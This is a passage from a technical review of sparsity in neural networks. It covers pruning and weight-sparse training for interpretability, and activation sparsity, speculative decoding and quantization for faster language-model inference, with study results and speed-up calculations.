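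Rewriting a trained dense model's weights takes less compute than training a sparse model from the start. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace each weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. The values between A and B serve as the circuit's units, each with few incoming and outgoing connections. They replaced all 48 attention and feedforward matrices in GPT-2 Small, then adjusted the nonzero values. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights. Their method used 20.6 million tokens instead of 2.9 billion, not counting the tokens used to train GPT-2 itself.

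The circuits from the two models were about equally good on two of four tasks. On the other two, ablating the sparse-trained model's circuit did little harm or even helped, so the circuit had missed whatever the model was using. But the test differed considerably from the OpenAI method. The sparse-trained model had only about 68% of these weights at zero and no activation sparsity, and Yan and colleagues ranked its units by estimated effect instead of learning switches.

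### Interference weights

Dense models might also be easier to understand if we could identify and ignore the connections that do nothing useful. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic tried this on a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They call a connection between interpretable parts an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. These weights are the by-products of overlapping directions mentioned earlier. The model's 4,096 tokens share a residual stream of 256 entries, so some unrelated tokens end up strongly connected.

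In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model should predict "E" after the token "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. Other parts of the model usually outweigh it, so removing it would have lowered the training loss very little. Someone who interpreted the model by its largest connections would find this one first and could easily mistake it for something the model had learned.

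The researchers therefore measured how much each connection changes the output, and whether removing it raises or lowers the loss. A connection's size was a poor guide to either. Nearly all the connections with the largest effects on the output were helpful, while those with moderate effects included both helpful and harmful ones. Removing the 70% with the smallest effects raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1.

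Writing out every connection separately had expanded the model from 2.9 million weights to about 331 million, so keeping 15% of the connections still leaves about 50 million, or 17 times as many weights as the original model has. In a random sample, about 48% of the connections were helpful on average, although many only slightly. Keeping 90% of the total benefit might take only about 2.4% of the connections, or 8 million, but this estimate ignores what happens when many are removed together.

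Weight-sparse training avoids much of this problem because most connections are exactly zero. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the OpenAI team calls this the method's big advantage but describes the expense as a "terrible cost". The method still helps only if the model's neurons and residual-stream entries have clear meanings.

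For dense models, Turner and colleagues doubt that a better way of ranking connections would help much. They think a sparse description may still exist, but that finding it would require dividing the model into different parts. For example, if tokens were grouped by language or part of speech, a few general connections might replace thousands of separate ones.

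## Does pruning an existing network make it easier to interpret?

Pruning a finished network takes much less compute than training a weight-sparse model from the start, and it often reduces accuracy only slightly. But in most experiments it hasn't produced the small, readable circuits that would make many compressed models already in use easier to understand without extra work. The clearest exceptions are two narrower methods, one that changes only a network's final layer and another that prunes the network for a single image.

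### Single units

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) pruned the image classifier ResNet-50 in rounds. In each round, they removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. Eight rounds leave 16.8% of the weights.

They then looked for units that match human concepts, using a method called network dissection. It compares the area of an image where a unit is strongly active with areas that people have labelled as particular colours, textures, objects or scenes. A unit counts as interpretable if the overlap is more than 5% of the total area the two cover together. This is a lenient standard, since two areas of 100 pixels each need to overlap by only 10 pixels.

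The number of interpretable units, out of 2,048 examined, held steady until only about 16.8% of the weights remained, then gradually declined. Accuracy began to fall at about the same point. The number of interpretable units never rose, though it should have if the surplus weights had been obscuring a simpler network.

The total number of interpretable units can stay steady even when individual units change. After pruning removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept. So only a little over half of the originally interpretable units kept their concept, although retraining may account for some of the change.

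In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) pruned another image classifier, GoogLeNet, using several methods. They found no significant relationship between the amount of pruning and an automated interpretability score. Some networks with extremely low accuracy still scored well, so the score is weak evidence of whether a person could understand the network's correct decisions.

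Pruning affects which features a model has. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compares sparse autoencoders trained on language models before and after pruning, and reports that rare features survive far better than common ones. This difference in survival doesn't make the remaining features easier to interpret.

### Sparse attention

Attention can also be made sparse by replacing the usual softmax function, which gives every token some weight, with sparsemax, which can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. For the scores (1, 0.6, 0), softmax gives weights of about (0.49, 0.33, 0.18), while sparsemax gives (0.7, 0.3, 0). The zero doesn't necessarily mean that the third token didn't matter.

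Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested whether sparse attention is easier to interpret on three text classification tasks. Attention is hard to interpret because it usually acts on internal vectors, which already mix information from many words. The researchers measured how evenly the words influenced each vector, from 0 (a single word) to 1 (all words equally). The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93, and sparse attention lowered them only slightly in most cases. On film reviews, sparser attention also agreed less well with direct estimates of each word's importance.

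They also report that the influence on the final prediction spread over more words as attention became sparser. But the correlations they give are negative, which would mean it spread over fewer, so this part of the evidence is unclear. They note that an earlier study found sparse attention helpful by a different measure.

A later method has had more success with a different goal, making circuits simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training an existing transformer further, penalizing attention connections while requiring that the original loss not rise. This concentrated the computation for a task in a few heads and connections. It doesn't solve the problem that Meister and colleagues identified, because a vector at one position can still contain information from many other positions.

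### Circuits in pruned vision transformers

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether pruning simplifies whole computations. The main model was DeiT-III, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The main pruning method, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the smallest results.

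Pruned networks usually need further training, or finetuning, to recover their accuracy. Finetuning itself changes a network, so Zhang also finetuned an unpruned copy in the same way.

| Measure | Original | Finetuned, unpruned | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.7% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| Modularity of the weights | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| How well neurons separate classes | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
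| Share of nodes in a class circuit | 15.0% | about 0.2 points larger | 15.8% | 15.8% |

The 70% pruned model's neurons separate classes less well than the original's, but finetuning an unpruned copy lowered the score even more. Without that copy for comparison, the effect of finetuning could be mistaken for damage from pruning.

Modularity measures how cleanly a layer's neurons divide into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups, compared with a copy whose weights are shuffled. Pruning to 70% sparsity doubled modularity. Most of the increase came from the positions of the zeros. When the comparison copy kept the zeros in place and shuffled only the remaining weights, the pruned model scored 0.33 instead of 0.54.

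A class circuit reproduces the model's decisions about whether an image belongs to one class, such as zebras. Zhang extracted circuits for 100 classes much as Gao and colleagues did, but guarded against two of the problems that Drori had found in weight-sparse models. The circuits had to match the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, and the normalisation layers could not amplify the remaining nodes to make up for missing ones. Zhang also trimmed the circuits from every model to the same level of faithfulness, since a less faithful circuit can be smaller.

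The original model's circuits contained about 11,000 of its 74,160 nodes, and the pruned models' circuits contained slightly more. The pruned circuits had far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. A circuit in the original model used 22.8% of the weights. In the 70% pruned model, it used 24.2% of the remaining 30%, or about 7% of the original number. Someone studying a pruned circuit would have fewer connections to follow but at least as many nodes to understand.

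Pruning did not make the circuits more separate either. In the original model, nodes shared by at least 90% of the class circuits made up 17.7% of an average circuit. This share rose to 18.4% after 70% pruning and 19.7% after 90% pruning.

A network can become more modular without its decisions becoming simpler, because modularity measures only how neurons are connected. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 connections and pruning removes the weakest 700. The neuron may now belong more clearly to one group, but it can still contribute to the same classes in nearly the same way. A decision can also use neurons from many groups. Neither of Zhang's pruning methods takes into account which class a weight contributes to, so neither encourages the network to keep classes separate.

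The exact circuit sizes depend on the search. Changing how strongly it favoured small circuits moved the original model's average circuit size from 7.5% to 20.6% on a sample of 20 classes, though the pruned models' circuits remained larger each time. When Zhang replaced the missing nodes with activations from other images instead of averages, the difference disappeared for a 90% pruned model. The pruned models' circuits were not clearly smaller in any version of the test. The study covers two similar vision transformers, so other architectures could behave differently.

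The circuits do seem to contain weights that matter for their classes. In a separate test, Zhang pruned 70% of the weights without finetuning, then restored some of the pruned weights in a class's circuit. This undid 93% of the damage to the classes' scores, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%.

### Clearer saliency maps or a more fragile network?

However, some evidence suggests that pruning can help. A saliency map marks the pixels that most influenced a classifier's decision. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, pruned ResNet-18, a smaller classifier, on a dataset with ten classes. Removing 10–20% of the weights made the maps concentrate on fewer pixels. For one of the two mapping methods, accuracy also fell faster when the researchers removed the pixels the map ranked highest, which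 usually means that the map has correctly identified the influential pixels.

But a fragile network loses accuracy quickly whichever pixels are missing. Zhang found that pruned vision transformers lost confidence faster even when pixels were removed in random order. The maps' advantage over a random order fell from 0.18 in the original model to 0.14 at 70% sparsity and 0.01 at 90%. Suwal and colleagues don't report results for random removal or compare their networks with a retrained unpruned one, so it is hard to tell how much of their improvement is real.

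Their results for concepts also differed from their results for maps. They used an automatic method to group image patches into the concepts behind the "parachute" class. From 30% pruning onwards, these concepts increasingly mixed parachutes with water, fabric and unrelated textures. At 70%, most were mixed or irrelevant, although accuracy had fallen only from 84.2% to 84.0%. This was a visual judgement about one class, but it suggests that pruning can change a network's concepts even when its accuracy barely changes.

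### Do dead units mean that interpretability has collapsed?

In *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) report a "catastrophic interpretability collapse" at extreme sparsity. Their experiment concerns sparse activations, not pruned weights. They trained a network to compress images into ten numbers and reconstruct the images from those numbers, and attached a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 units. They then reduced the number of units that could be active per image from 500 to 50.

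The images came from two artificial datasets, dSprites (simple black-and-white shapes) and Shapes3D (coloured objects in a room). A unit counted as dead if it fired on fewer than one image in 1,000.

| Dataset | Dead with 500 active | Dead with 50 active |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Shapes3D | 4.8% | 62.7% |

Replacing the fixed limit with an L1 penalty left even more units dead, 41.7% on dSprites and 90.6% on Shapes3D. Another 100 rounds of training revived almost none on dSprites and only about 3% of all units on Shapes3D. The reconstructions stayed about as accurate. A disentanglement score, which measures how far each property of the image is represented by its own number in the compressed code, stayed level on dSprites and declined only gradually on Shapes3D.

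One possible explanation is that the measurements describe different parts of the network. The disentanglement score applies to the ten-number code, while the dead units are in the attached autoencoder, so one can change without the other. This is simpler than the explanation from Roy and colleagues, who treat the result as a paradox in which standard scores miss the collapse.

The number of dead units is also a poor measure of interpretability. A unit that never fires contributes nothing, so nobody has to explain it. But the count doesn't show whether the unit's concept has disappeared or moved into another unit that now responds to several things.

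Some increase is also to be expected, because the average unit fires on 6.1% of images when 500 of the 8,192 units are active but on only 0.6% when 50 are, which is much closer to the 0.1% cutoff. Halving the cutoff barely changed the results, so many units really were almost silent. But five properties fully describe a dSprites image and six a Shapes3D image, so it isn't clear why a network would need thousands of units to represent them.

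In Zhang's experiments, the share of dead latents in the autoencoders fell from 85.9% for the original model to 68.3% for the 70% pruned one, but the active latents became slightly worse at separating classes, which is a more direct measure of interpretability.

The number of units that specialise in one property would be better evidence, but Roy and colleagues' figures conflict. For dSprites, one table lists 1,188 specialised units at the final sparsity, but another lists 1,188 at the start and 328 at the end.

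They also predict that the collapse will be worse on real images, because Shapes3D is more complex than dSprites and had more dead units. Two artificial datasets that differ in several ways can't establish that trend, and photographs contain far more concepts, which might leave fewer units unused. The experiment shows that this kind of network can lose many of its units without reconstructing images any less accurately, but it doesn't establish a fundamental limit.

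### A sparse final layer

*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* provides the clearest evidence that sparsity can help people. Wong, Santurkar and Madry replaced only the final layer, using a penalty on the number and size of its weights. In ResNet-50, each class could then depend on about 20–30 features instead of 2,048, and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%. Accuracy fell further on a dataset of ten kinds of places, from 83.3% to 77.4%.

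To test whether people understood the result, the researchers showed them pictures of five features that the model used for an unnamed class, and the weight of each, then asked them to guess which of three images the model would score highest for that class. They were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the ordinary one; random guessing would give 33.3%. The ordinary layer spreads each decision over so many features that any five of them explain little.

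The researchers also used the sparse layer to find a fault in a language model. Others had trained the model to detect toxic comments without relying on words for religious, national or sexual identities, but the sparse layer showed that it now treated such words as evidence that a comment was *not* toxic. When the researchers added "christianity" to toxic comments, the sparse version classified them as harmless 74.4% of the time. The original model made the same mistake 62.2% of the time, so it had the fault too.

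Setting a single feature to zero corrected over 30% of the image classifier's mistakes. In about 70% of those cases, people who didn't know the classes agreed that the pattern behind the wrong answer was visible in the image. They said this of a randomly chosen feature about 17% of the time.

This method explains how the final layer combines features. How the network computes the features remains as hard to understand as before.

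### Pruning for one image at a time

A neuron that responds to several things may respond to only one of them in a particular image. Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023), in *SPADE*, use this to explain individual decisions. They make many slightly altered copies of an image and run them through the network. For each layer, they then look for a sparse set of weights W̃ that minimises

‖W̃X − Y‖²

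where X holds the layer's inputs for those copies and Y holds its original outputs. Connections that matter only for other images tend to disappear. An ordinary explanation method then examines the pruned network, while the original continues to make the predictions.

For example, a network misclassified two images as a cigarette lighter. A standard picture of what activates the "lighter" output gave no useful clue about why. After the network was pruned separately for each image, the picture showed match heads for one and flames for the other.

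To test saliency maps against a known answer, the researchers trained ResNet-50 to misclassify images containing certain emoji. A good map should rank the emoji's pixels above the rest. Pruning raised the average score across ten mapping methods from 91.0% to 96.6%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Wong and colleagues' sparse final layer raised it only to 91.5%.

Results on ordinary images were more mixed. A faster version of SPADE made eight of the ten methods better at finding pixels that restored the original model's confidence, but LIME's score, which had been the highest, fell from 73.2 to 65.4.

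In one study, 24 volunteers used a picture of what activates a class output to choose which of two image regions was responsible for that output. They chose the expected region 69.8% of the time with SPADE and 56.7% without it. Much of the improvement came from a drop in undecided answers, from 22.9% to 12.6%. The expected region was chosen by another explanation method applied to the unpruned network, so the study measures agreement with that method rather than with a known correct answer.

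The most accurate version takes about 16 minutes per image and the fastest about 3 seconds. Neither explains the network as a whole, because each image needs a different set of weights.

### Deleting weights and learning without them

Ordinary pruning begins after training has determined what each node does. It removes the weights that matter least, so the remaining nodes unsurprisingly keep much the same roles. In Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models, by contrast, having few connections affects what the network learns. Zhang suggests this is why sparse training has produced smaller circuits and pruning hasn't.

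The successful methods in this section also do more than delete redundant weights. The sparse final layer is trained afresh with a sparsity penalty, and the attention method retrains the model with one. SPADE keeps only what the network needs to process a single image. Yan and colleagues split each weight matrix into two sparse ones, which creates new units. In their tests, exact factorisations into dense matrices needed more connections to reproduce the same behaviour, so at least part of the benefit came from the sparse connections.

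Training with few weights doesn't always make a network easier to interpret. Frankle and Bau reset their pruned networks to near the start of training and retrained them with the pruned weights held at zero, but the units became no more interpretable. This may be because the networks kept about one weight in six, compared with one in 1,000 in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, or because a dense network had determined which weights survived. Frankle and Bau also examined only single units, so they would have missed any simplification of the circuits. Nobody has yet separated these explanations. Zhang proposes training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch, which would show whether the result depends on when sparsity is introduced.

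## How much faster does activation sparsity make a language model?

Activation sparsity lets a language model run faster by skipping inactive units. In published tests, this has made models about 1.2 to 2 times as fast when serving one user at a time. Much of the gain in the feedforward layers disappears when the model serves many users at once.

### Reading weights takes most of the time

A language model generates one token at a time. For each token, the processor fetches nearly all of the model's weights from memory and uses each one in a single multiplication. Fetching a weight takes far longer than multiplying by it.

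In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) estimated how long OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, spends on arithmetic and on reading its weights when it runs on eight A100 graphics processors (GPUs). Generating 128 tokens takes about 18 milliseconds of arithmetic but 2,600 milliseconds of reading, because the GPUs read the weights again for each token, 41 terabytes in total. Processing a 128-token prompt takes the same amount of arithmetic but only about 21 milliseconds of reading, because the model handles all the tokens together and the GPUs read the weights once. Activation sparsity therefore helps mainly with generating text, not with processing the prompt.

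A zero activation makes one row or column of a weight matrix unnecessary, and the computer saves time mostly by not fetching it. GPUs fetch memory in blocks, usually of 128 bytes, so engineers have to store each skippable row or column contiguously. If its weights were scattered, the GPU would still fetch many of them because they would share blocks with weights it needs.

### The limit on the gain

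Let f be the share of the weight traffic that sparsity affects, and s the share of that traffic the computer can skip. If reading weights takes all the time, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f(1 − s))

In Llama 3.1 8B, the feedforward layers hold 5.6 billion of the 8 billion weights. Another 0.5 billion or so are in a table that turns tokens into vectors, and the computer reads only one row of that table per token. It therefore reads about 7.5 billion weights per token, so f is about 0.75. Halving the feedforward traffic makes the model at most 1/(0.25 + 0.375) = 1.6 times as fast. Skipping the feedforward layers entirely would make it only 4 times as fast.

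Real speedups are smaller because the formula leaves out the time spent deciding what to skip, starting each operation, and reading stored information about earlier tokens.

### Three ways to choose what to skip

Szatkowski and colleagues sort existing methods by where they get the pattern of zeros.

- *Input-based* methods drop the small entries of the vector going into each matrix. The model has already computed this vector, so the choice costs almost nothing, and it saves traffic in all three matrices.
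- *Gate-based* methods compute the gate vector in full and skip the neurons whose gate is close to zero. This saves traffic in W_u and W_d, but the computer still has to read all of W_g, which is a third of the layer.
- *Predictor-based* methods use a small extra network to guess which neurons will be inactive. This can save traffic in all three matrices, but someone has to train the predictor, the computer has to read its weights, and a wrong guess can remove a neuron that the model needed.

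The table shows the formula's results for Llama 3.1 8B with sparsity only in the feedforward layers. It assumes a predictor with 1,024 hidden units, the size that *Polar Sparsity* (Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues, 2025) used for a different model. This predictor would add about 11% to each feedforward layer's weights.

| Method | Feedforward weights it always reads | Limit at 50% sparsity | Limit at 90% sparsity |
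|---|---|---|---|
| Input-based | None | 1.6× | 3.1× |
| Gate-based | The gate matrix (33%) | 1.3× | 1.8× |
| Predictor-based | The predictor (an extra 11%) | 1.4× | 2.5× |

This comparison is somewhat unfair because the vectors don't tolerate the same sparsity. This model's critical sparsity is 52% for the intermediate vector, which predictors usually target, and 28% for the gate. At those levels, the speedup is limited to about 1.45× with a perfect predictor and 1.16× with the gate.

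Szatkowski and colleagues found that the input vector tolerates about as much sparsity as the gate. They therefore consider input-based methods the most practical choice without a predictor, although gate-based ones might do better in models above about 30 billion parameters. A gate-based rule also doesn't account for the up-projection, so it would drop a neuron with a gate of 0.1 and an up-projection of 30 (value 3) before one with a gate of 1 and an up-projection of 0.5 (value 0.5).

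### Deja Vu and the return to ReLU

Deja Vu showed that a predictor could make a very large model faster. Liu, Wang and colleagues began by running OPT models twice on each input. They recorded which attention heads and neurons had large outputs in the first run, and used only those in the second. The results stayed about the same when the second run left out up to 80% of the heads and 95% of the neurons, or about 85% of the parameters in these layers.

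This procedure saves no time, because the first run uses the whole model. The researchers needed a fast way to predict the pattern, since a feedforward layer of OPT-175B takes only 0.2 milliseconds. Standard software for finding the best-matching neurons took more than 4 milliseconds, so they trained a small two-layer network to make the prediction for each layer. The model would still have lost time if every layer had to wait for its predictor. But the residual stream changes little from one layer to the next, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, so a predictor can use the vector from an earlier layer and run while the model is computing that layer.

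At about 75% sparsity, Deja Vu generated text 1.8 to 2 times as fast as FasterTransformer, NVIDIA's optimised software. It was 4.8 to 6 times as fast as the widely used Hugging Face software, but much of that difference comes from better programming rather than sparsity. The attention and feedforward layers took 32 of the 40 milliseconds spent on each token, and communication between GPUs took most of the rest. Skipping 75% of those 32 milliseconds would make the model 2.5 times as fast, so Deja Vu achieved a good part of the possible speedup.

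OPT uses ReLU, so most of its neurons output exactly zero. To get similar sparsity in newer models, Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the activation functions with ReLU and trained the models on another 30 billion tokens. They then added ReLUs after the normalisation layers, which made the inputs to other matrices sparse too, and trained these versions on 50 billion tokens.

| Model | Version | Operations per token | Average accuracy |
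|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | Original | 6.6 billion | 66.8% |
| Falcon 7B | ReLU | 4.1 billion | 65.2% |
| Falcon 7B | More ReLUs | 2.2 billion | 64.8% |
| Llama 7B | Original | 6.6 billion | 68.4% |
| Llama 7B | ReLU | 4.8 billion | 67.1% |
| Llama 7B | More ReLUs | 2.9 billion | 66.4% |

The table shows arithmetic operations, not time. Fewer operations should save time because each zero removes a whole row of weights, but they don't guarantee an equal gain in speed. The extra training was equivalent to about 3–5% of Llama's original training. In Llama, 62% of the inputs to the down-projection ended up as zeros, compared with 94% in Falcon. The researchers raised Llama's share to about 95% by using ReLU(x − 1), which sends every input below 1 to zero, with about the same accuracy as ordinary ReLU.

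### TEAL: skipping without retraining

Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues developed TEAL, a thresholding method that needs no predictor or extra training. It applies thresholds to the inputs of every matrix in the attention and feedforward layers. Setting these thresholds for Llama-3-8B takes less than an hour on one A100. TEAL's highest reported speeds are 1.53 times the baseline at 40% sparsity and 1.8 times at 50%, both for Llama-2 models on an A6000, a workstation GPU.

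The gains were smaller for Llama-3-8B. TEAL leaves the model's large output matrix dense, so f is about 0.93. The second column below gives the limit from the formula, and the others give measured speeds for one request at a time.

| Sparsity | Limit | A6000 | A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00× | 0.98× | 0.91× |
| 25% | 1.30× | 1.22× | 1.11× |
| 40% | 1.59× | 1.42× | 1.25× |
| 50% | 1.87× | 1.63× | 1.33× |

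On the A6000, TEAL came fairly close to the limit. With 16-bit weights, the ordinary model had to read about 680 gigabytes a second to generate 45 tokens a second. The A6000's memory can supply at most 768 gigabytes a second, so reading weights was the bottleneck. The A100 has much faster memory, which leaves less reading time to save and makes every other delay matter more. In the A100's 0% row, the special code made the model 9% slower without skipping anything.

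Because TEAL covers every matrix, it can also avoid extreme sparsity in any one of them. CATS, a gate-based method, makes only the up- and down-projections sparse. To reach 40% sparsity across Llama-2-7B, CATS has to zero about 90% of the intermediate vector, and the model then stops working properly.

Newer methods that need no retraining have not clearly improved on these speeds. *Sparse Brains are Also Adaptive Brains* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets a threshold for each layer in advance and adjusts it according to how surprising the text is. At about 50% sparsity, its models ran an average of only 20% faster on an A100.

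Song and colleagues rank neurons by their estimated effect on the output instead of by the size of their activations. They report up to 70% sparsity and 35% lower latency, which makes a model about 1.5 times as fast. However, their method first runs the model on each input token to score the neurons, and this run reads the weights that the method is meant to skip. When the model generates one token at a time, the speedup probably depends on how often it can reuse those scores.

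### Building the predictor into the model

A model designed for sparsity from the start can skip more computation. In *Spark Transformer*, You, Wu and colleagues (2025) at Google trained a version of Gemma-2 2B with the predictor built into each feedforward layer. The layer uses the first 1,024 entries of its 2,304-entry input to compute a score for each of 13,824 neurons, and keeps roughly the top 8%. It then reads the output weights and the weights that process the other 1,280 entries for those neurons only.

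The computer always reads the scoring weights, which make up 22% of the layer. It also reads about 8% of the other weights, so it reads about 28% of the layer in total. The predictor adds no parameters, and the researchers train it together with the rest of the model.

Finding the exact top 8% of scores would require sorting them, which is slow on AI chips. Google's standard approximate method made training more than ten times slower. The researchers instead keep every score more than about 1.4 standard deviations above the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 8% of them pass. The actual share stayed close to 8% throughout training.

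The model performed about as well as ordinary Gemma-2 on standard tests. It generated text 1.35 to 1.79 times as fast on a 16-core CPU, and 1.25 to 1.40 times as fast on a T4, an older, less powerful GPU. Part of the speedup came from sparse attention, which lets each token attend to at most 256 earlier tokens. Most of the gain came from the feedforward layers when prompts were short and from attention when they were long.

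Google also used activation sparsity in Gemma 3n, an open model for phones and laptops released in 2025. Its published configuration sets 95% sparsity for the first ten feedforward layers and none for the rest.

### Why the gain shrinks in batches

A company serving many users normally processes their requests in batches. The GPU reads each weight once and uses it for every request, so reading weights takes much less time per token. But the GPU can then skip a neuron's weights only if the neuron is inactive for every request in the batch.

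If each token independently skips a share s of the neurons, a batch of B tokens can skip only the neurons that every token skips, which is a share of s^B. With 90% sparsity and 16 requests processing one token each, that share is 0.9^16, or about 18.5%.

| Sparsity for one token | Batch of 4 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | under 0.01% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 66% | 19% | 0.1% |
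| 97% | 89% | 61% | 14% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, 90% sparsity in the feedforward layers would lower the limit from 3.1× for one request to about 1.16× for 16.

Real activation patterns overlap, so a group of tokens uses fewer neurons than it would if the patterns were independent. In OPT 6.7B, Mirzadeh and colleagues found that about half the neurons remained unused over the first 150 tokens of a text. With independent patterns and 97% sparsity, only about 1% would have remained unused. But these tokens came from the same text, and neighbouring tokens probably share more neurons than tokens from different people's requests. Liu, Wang and colleagues also found overlap between different inputs, and suggested grouping similar requests. This is hard when requests arrive unpredictably and users expect quick answers.

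The requests in a batch can also share one pattern of dropped activations, chosen as a compromise between them. TEAL's developers tried this by dropping activations that were small on average across the batch. At a batch size of 4, dropping about 38% of the inputs to one down-projection caused the same error as dropping 60% with a single request.

Shrestha and colleagues measured the overlap across whole models. In OPT-66B, the early layers stayed quite sparse even in large batches, because each token activated less than 1% of their neurons. Later layers became much denser. Llama-2-7B models that other researchers had converted to ReLU lost their sparsity quickly, so Shrestha and colleagues left the feedforward layers of their Llama models dense.

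They skipped attention heads instead. To avoid recomputing earlier tokens, a model stores a key and a value for each one in a KV cache. Each request has its own cache, so the model can skip a head's part of one request's cache whatever the other requests need. The caches also take up more of the memory traffic as batches grow. With 16 requests of 8,192 tokens each, Llama 3.1 8B reads about 17 gigabytes of cache at every step, compared with 15 gigabytes of weights. The feedforward layers then account for only about 35% of the traffic, so skipping 18.5% of them would make the model at most about 1.07 times as fast.

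With both kinds of sparsity, OPT-66B ran 1.66 times as fast as the dense model on a single request and 2.2 times as fast on a batch of 64. In large batches, it was up to twice as fast as with Deja Vu's approach. In large batches with sparsity only in attention, Llama-2 models ran 1.85 times as fast as their dense versions and Llama 3.1 70B ran 1.51 times as fast. Attention sparsity alone gave only small gains in small batches, where the feedforward layers still take most of the time.

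Prediction time also affects the speedup. With 64 requests, predicting which neurons to use took about four times as long as predicting which heads to use. After subtracting prediction time, skipping half the heads saved about 1.4 milliseconds per attention layer, while a similar level of feedforward sparsity saved only about 0.2 milliseconds.

These attention results came with a drop in average accuracy of about one percentage point, but Llama-2-7B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 41.8% to 35.6%.

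Very large batches can also restore some of the benefit of feedforward sparsity. Once the processor spends most of its time on arithmetic, skipping multiplications for each token can save time even if the processor has to read all the weights. You et al. observed this on a CPU while processing prompts in chunks. Going from one token per chunk to two barely increased the Spark model's throughput, because the two tokens used mostly different neurons. The ordinary model's throughput stopped rising at about 8 tokens, when arithmetic became the limit, but the Spark model's kept rising up to about 64. GPUs can do far more arithmetic for each byte they read, so they would need larger batches before arithmetic became the limit.

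### Speculative decoding and quantization

Activation sparsity is one of several competing ways to reduce the time spent reading weights. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, so it may accept several tokens each time it reads its weights. Unlike removing small activations, standard speculative decoding doesn't change the quality of the text, because the large model rejects drafted tokens that don't match its own predictions.

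For a single request, speculative decoding usually gives a larger speedup than activation sparsity. *AgentSpec* (2026) reports that EAGLE-3, a leading drafting method, made Qwen-3-8B more than 2.5 times as fast at writing code. The gain shrank when requests were batched, and in batches of more than 32 the model ran slower than without drafting. The benefit also depends on how predictable the text is. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, tested several methods on vLLM, a widely used system for running language models, and found that the number of drafted tokens the model accepted varied considerably between requests and datasets. Measured speeds also fell well short of the theoretical limits.

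The two methods can work together, but they partly get in each other's way, because checking several drafted tokens at once is a small batch. Suppose the small model drafts γ tokens, each draft costs a fraction c of one run of the large model, and the γ tokens together leave a share S of the large model unused. Mirzadeh and colleagues calculate the gain over ordinary speculative decoding as

speed-up = (cγ + 1) / (cγ + 1 − S)

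For OPT 6.7B with 16 drafted tokens, they report a gain of 1.27 times, compared with 1.20 if the tokens' patterns had been independent. With 64 drafted tokens, the gain was about 1.14, and there would have been almost no gain if the patterns had been independent. Drafted tokens are neighbours in one text, so their patterns overlap more than those of requests from different users. Overlap also affects mixture-of-experts models. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (Ranjan, Teru and colleagues, 2026) uses it to predict how many experts a group of tokens needs.

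Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. By the same formula, storing the attention and feedforward weights of Llama-3-8B in 8 bits can speed up the model by at most 1.87×, the same limit as TEAL at 50% sparsity. With 4 bits, the limit is about 3.3×. Quantization also reduces the memory the model needs, whereas activation sparsity requires every weight to remain available. Quantized weights still reduce memory traffic in a batch, because every request uses them. For most people running a model, quantization is therefore the better first step.

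Sparsity can then reduce the traffic further. At 4 bits and 50% sparsity, the speedup limit for Llama-3-8B rises to about 5.4×. The combined errors seem manageable, at least at moderate sparsity. Deja Vu kept roughly the same accuracy with 4-bit weights and 75% sparsity. In TEAL's tests on Llama-2-7B, perplexity began to rise sharply at about the same sparsity regardless of how many bits the weights had.

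The combined speed is less certain, because both tests measured only output quality. TEAL's developers say that the full gain requires new code for weights that are both quantized and selectively read, which they left for future work. That code would also have to be very efficient, because once quantization has cut the reading time to a quarter, choosing what to skip takes up a much larger share of the remaining time.

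## Why are zero weights hard to turn into speed?

A matrix with half its weights at zero often takes up as much memory as the full matrix and runs no faster. The computer has to record where the remaining weights are, and the fastest parts of a GPU work only on regular blocks of numbers. These problems often offset the advantage that zero weights seem to have over zero activations. A zero weight is zero for every token and every request in a batch, so the computer never has to store or fetch it.

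Without retraining, most language models can lose only about half their weights before their performance drops sharply. Lu, Wang and colleagues pruned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with two standard methods (*Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models*, 2026). Removing half the weights raised perplexity from 5.5 to about 7 or 8, and removing 70% raised it to at least 69.

### Storing the positions

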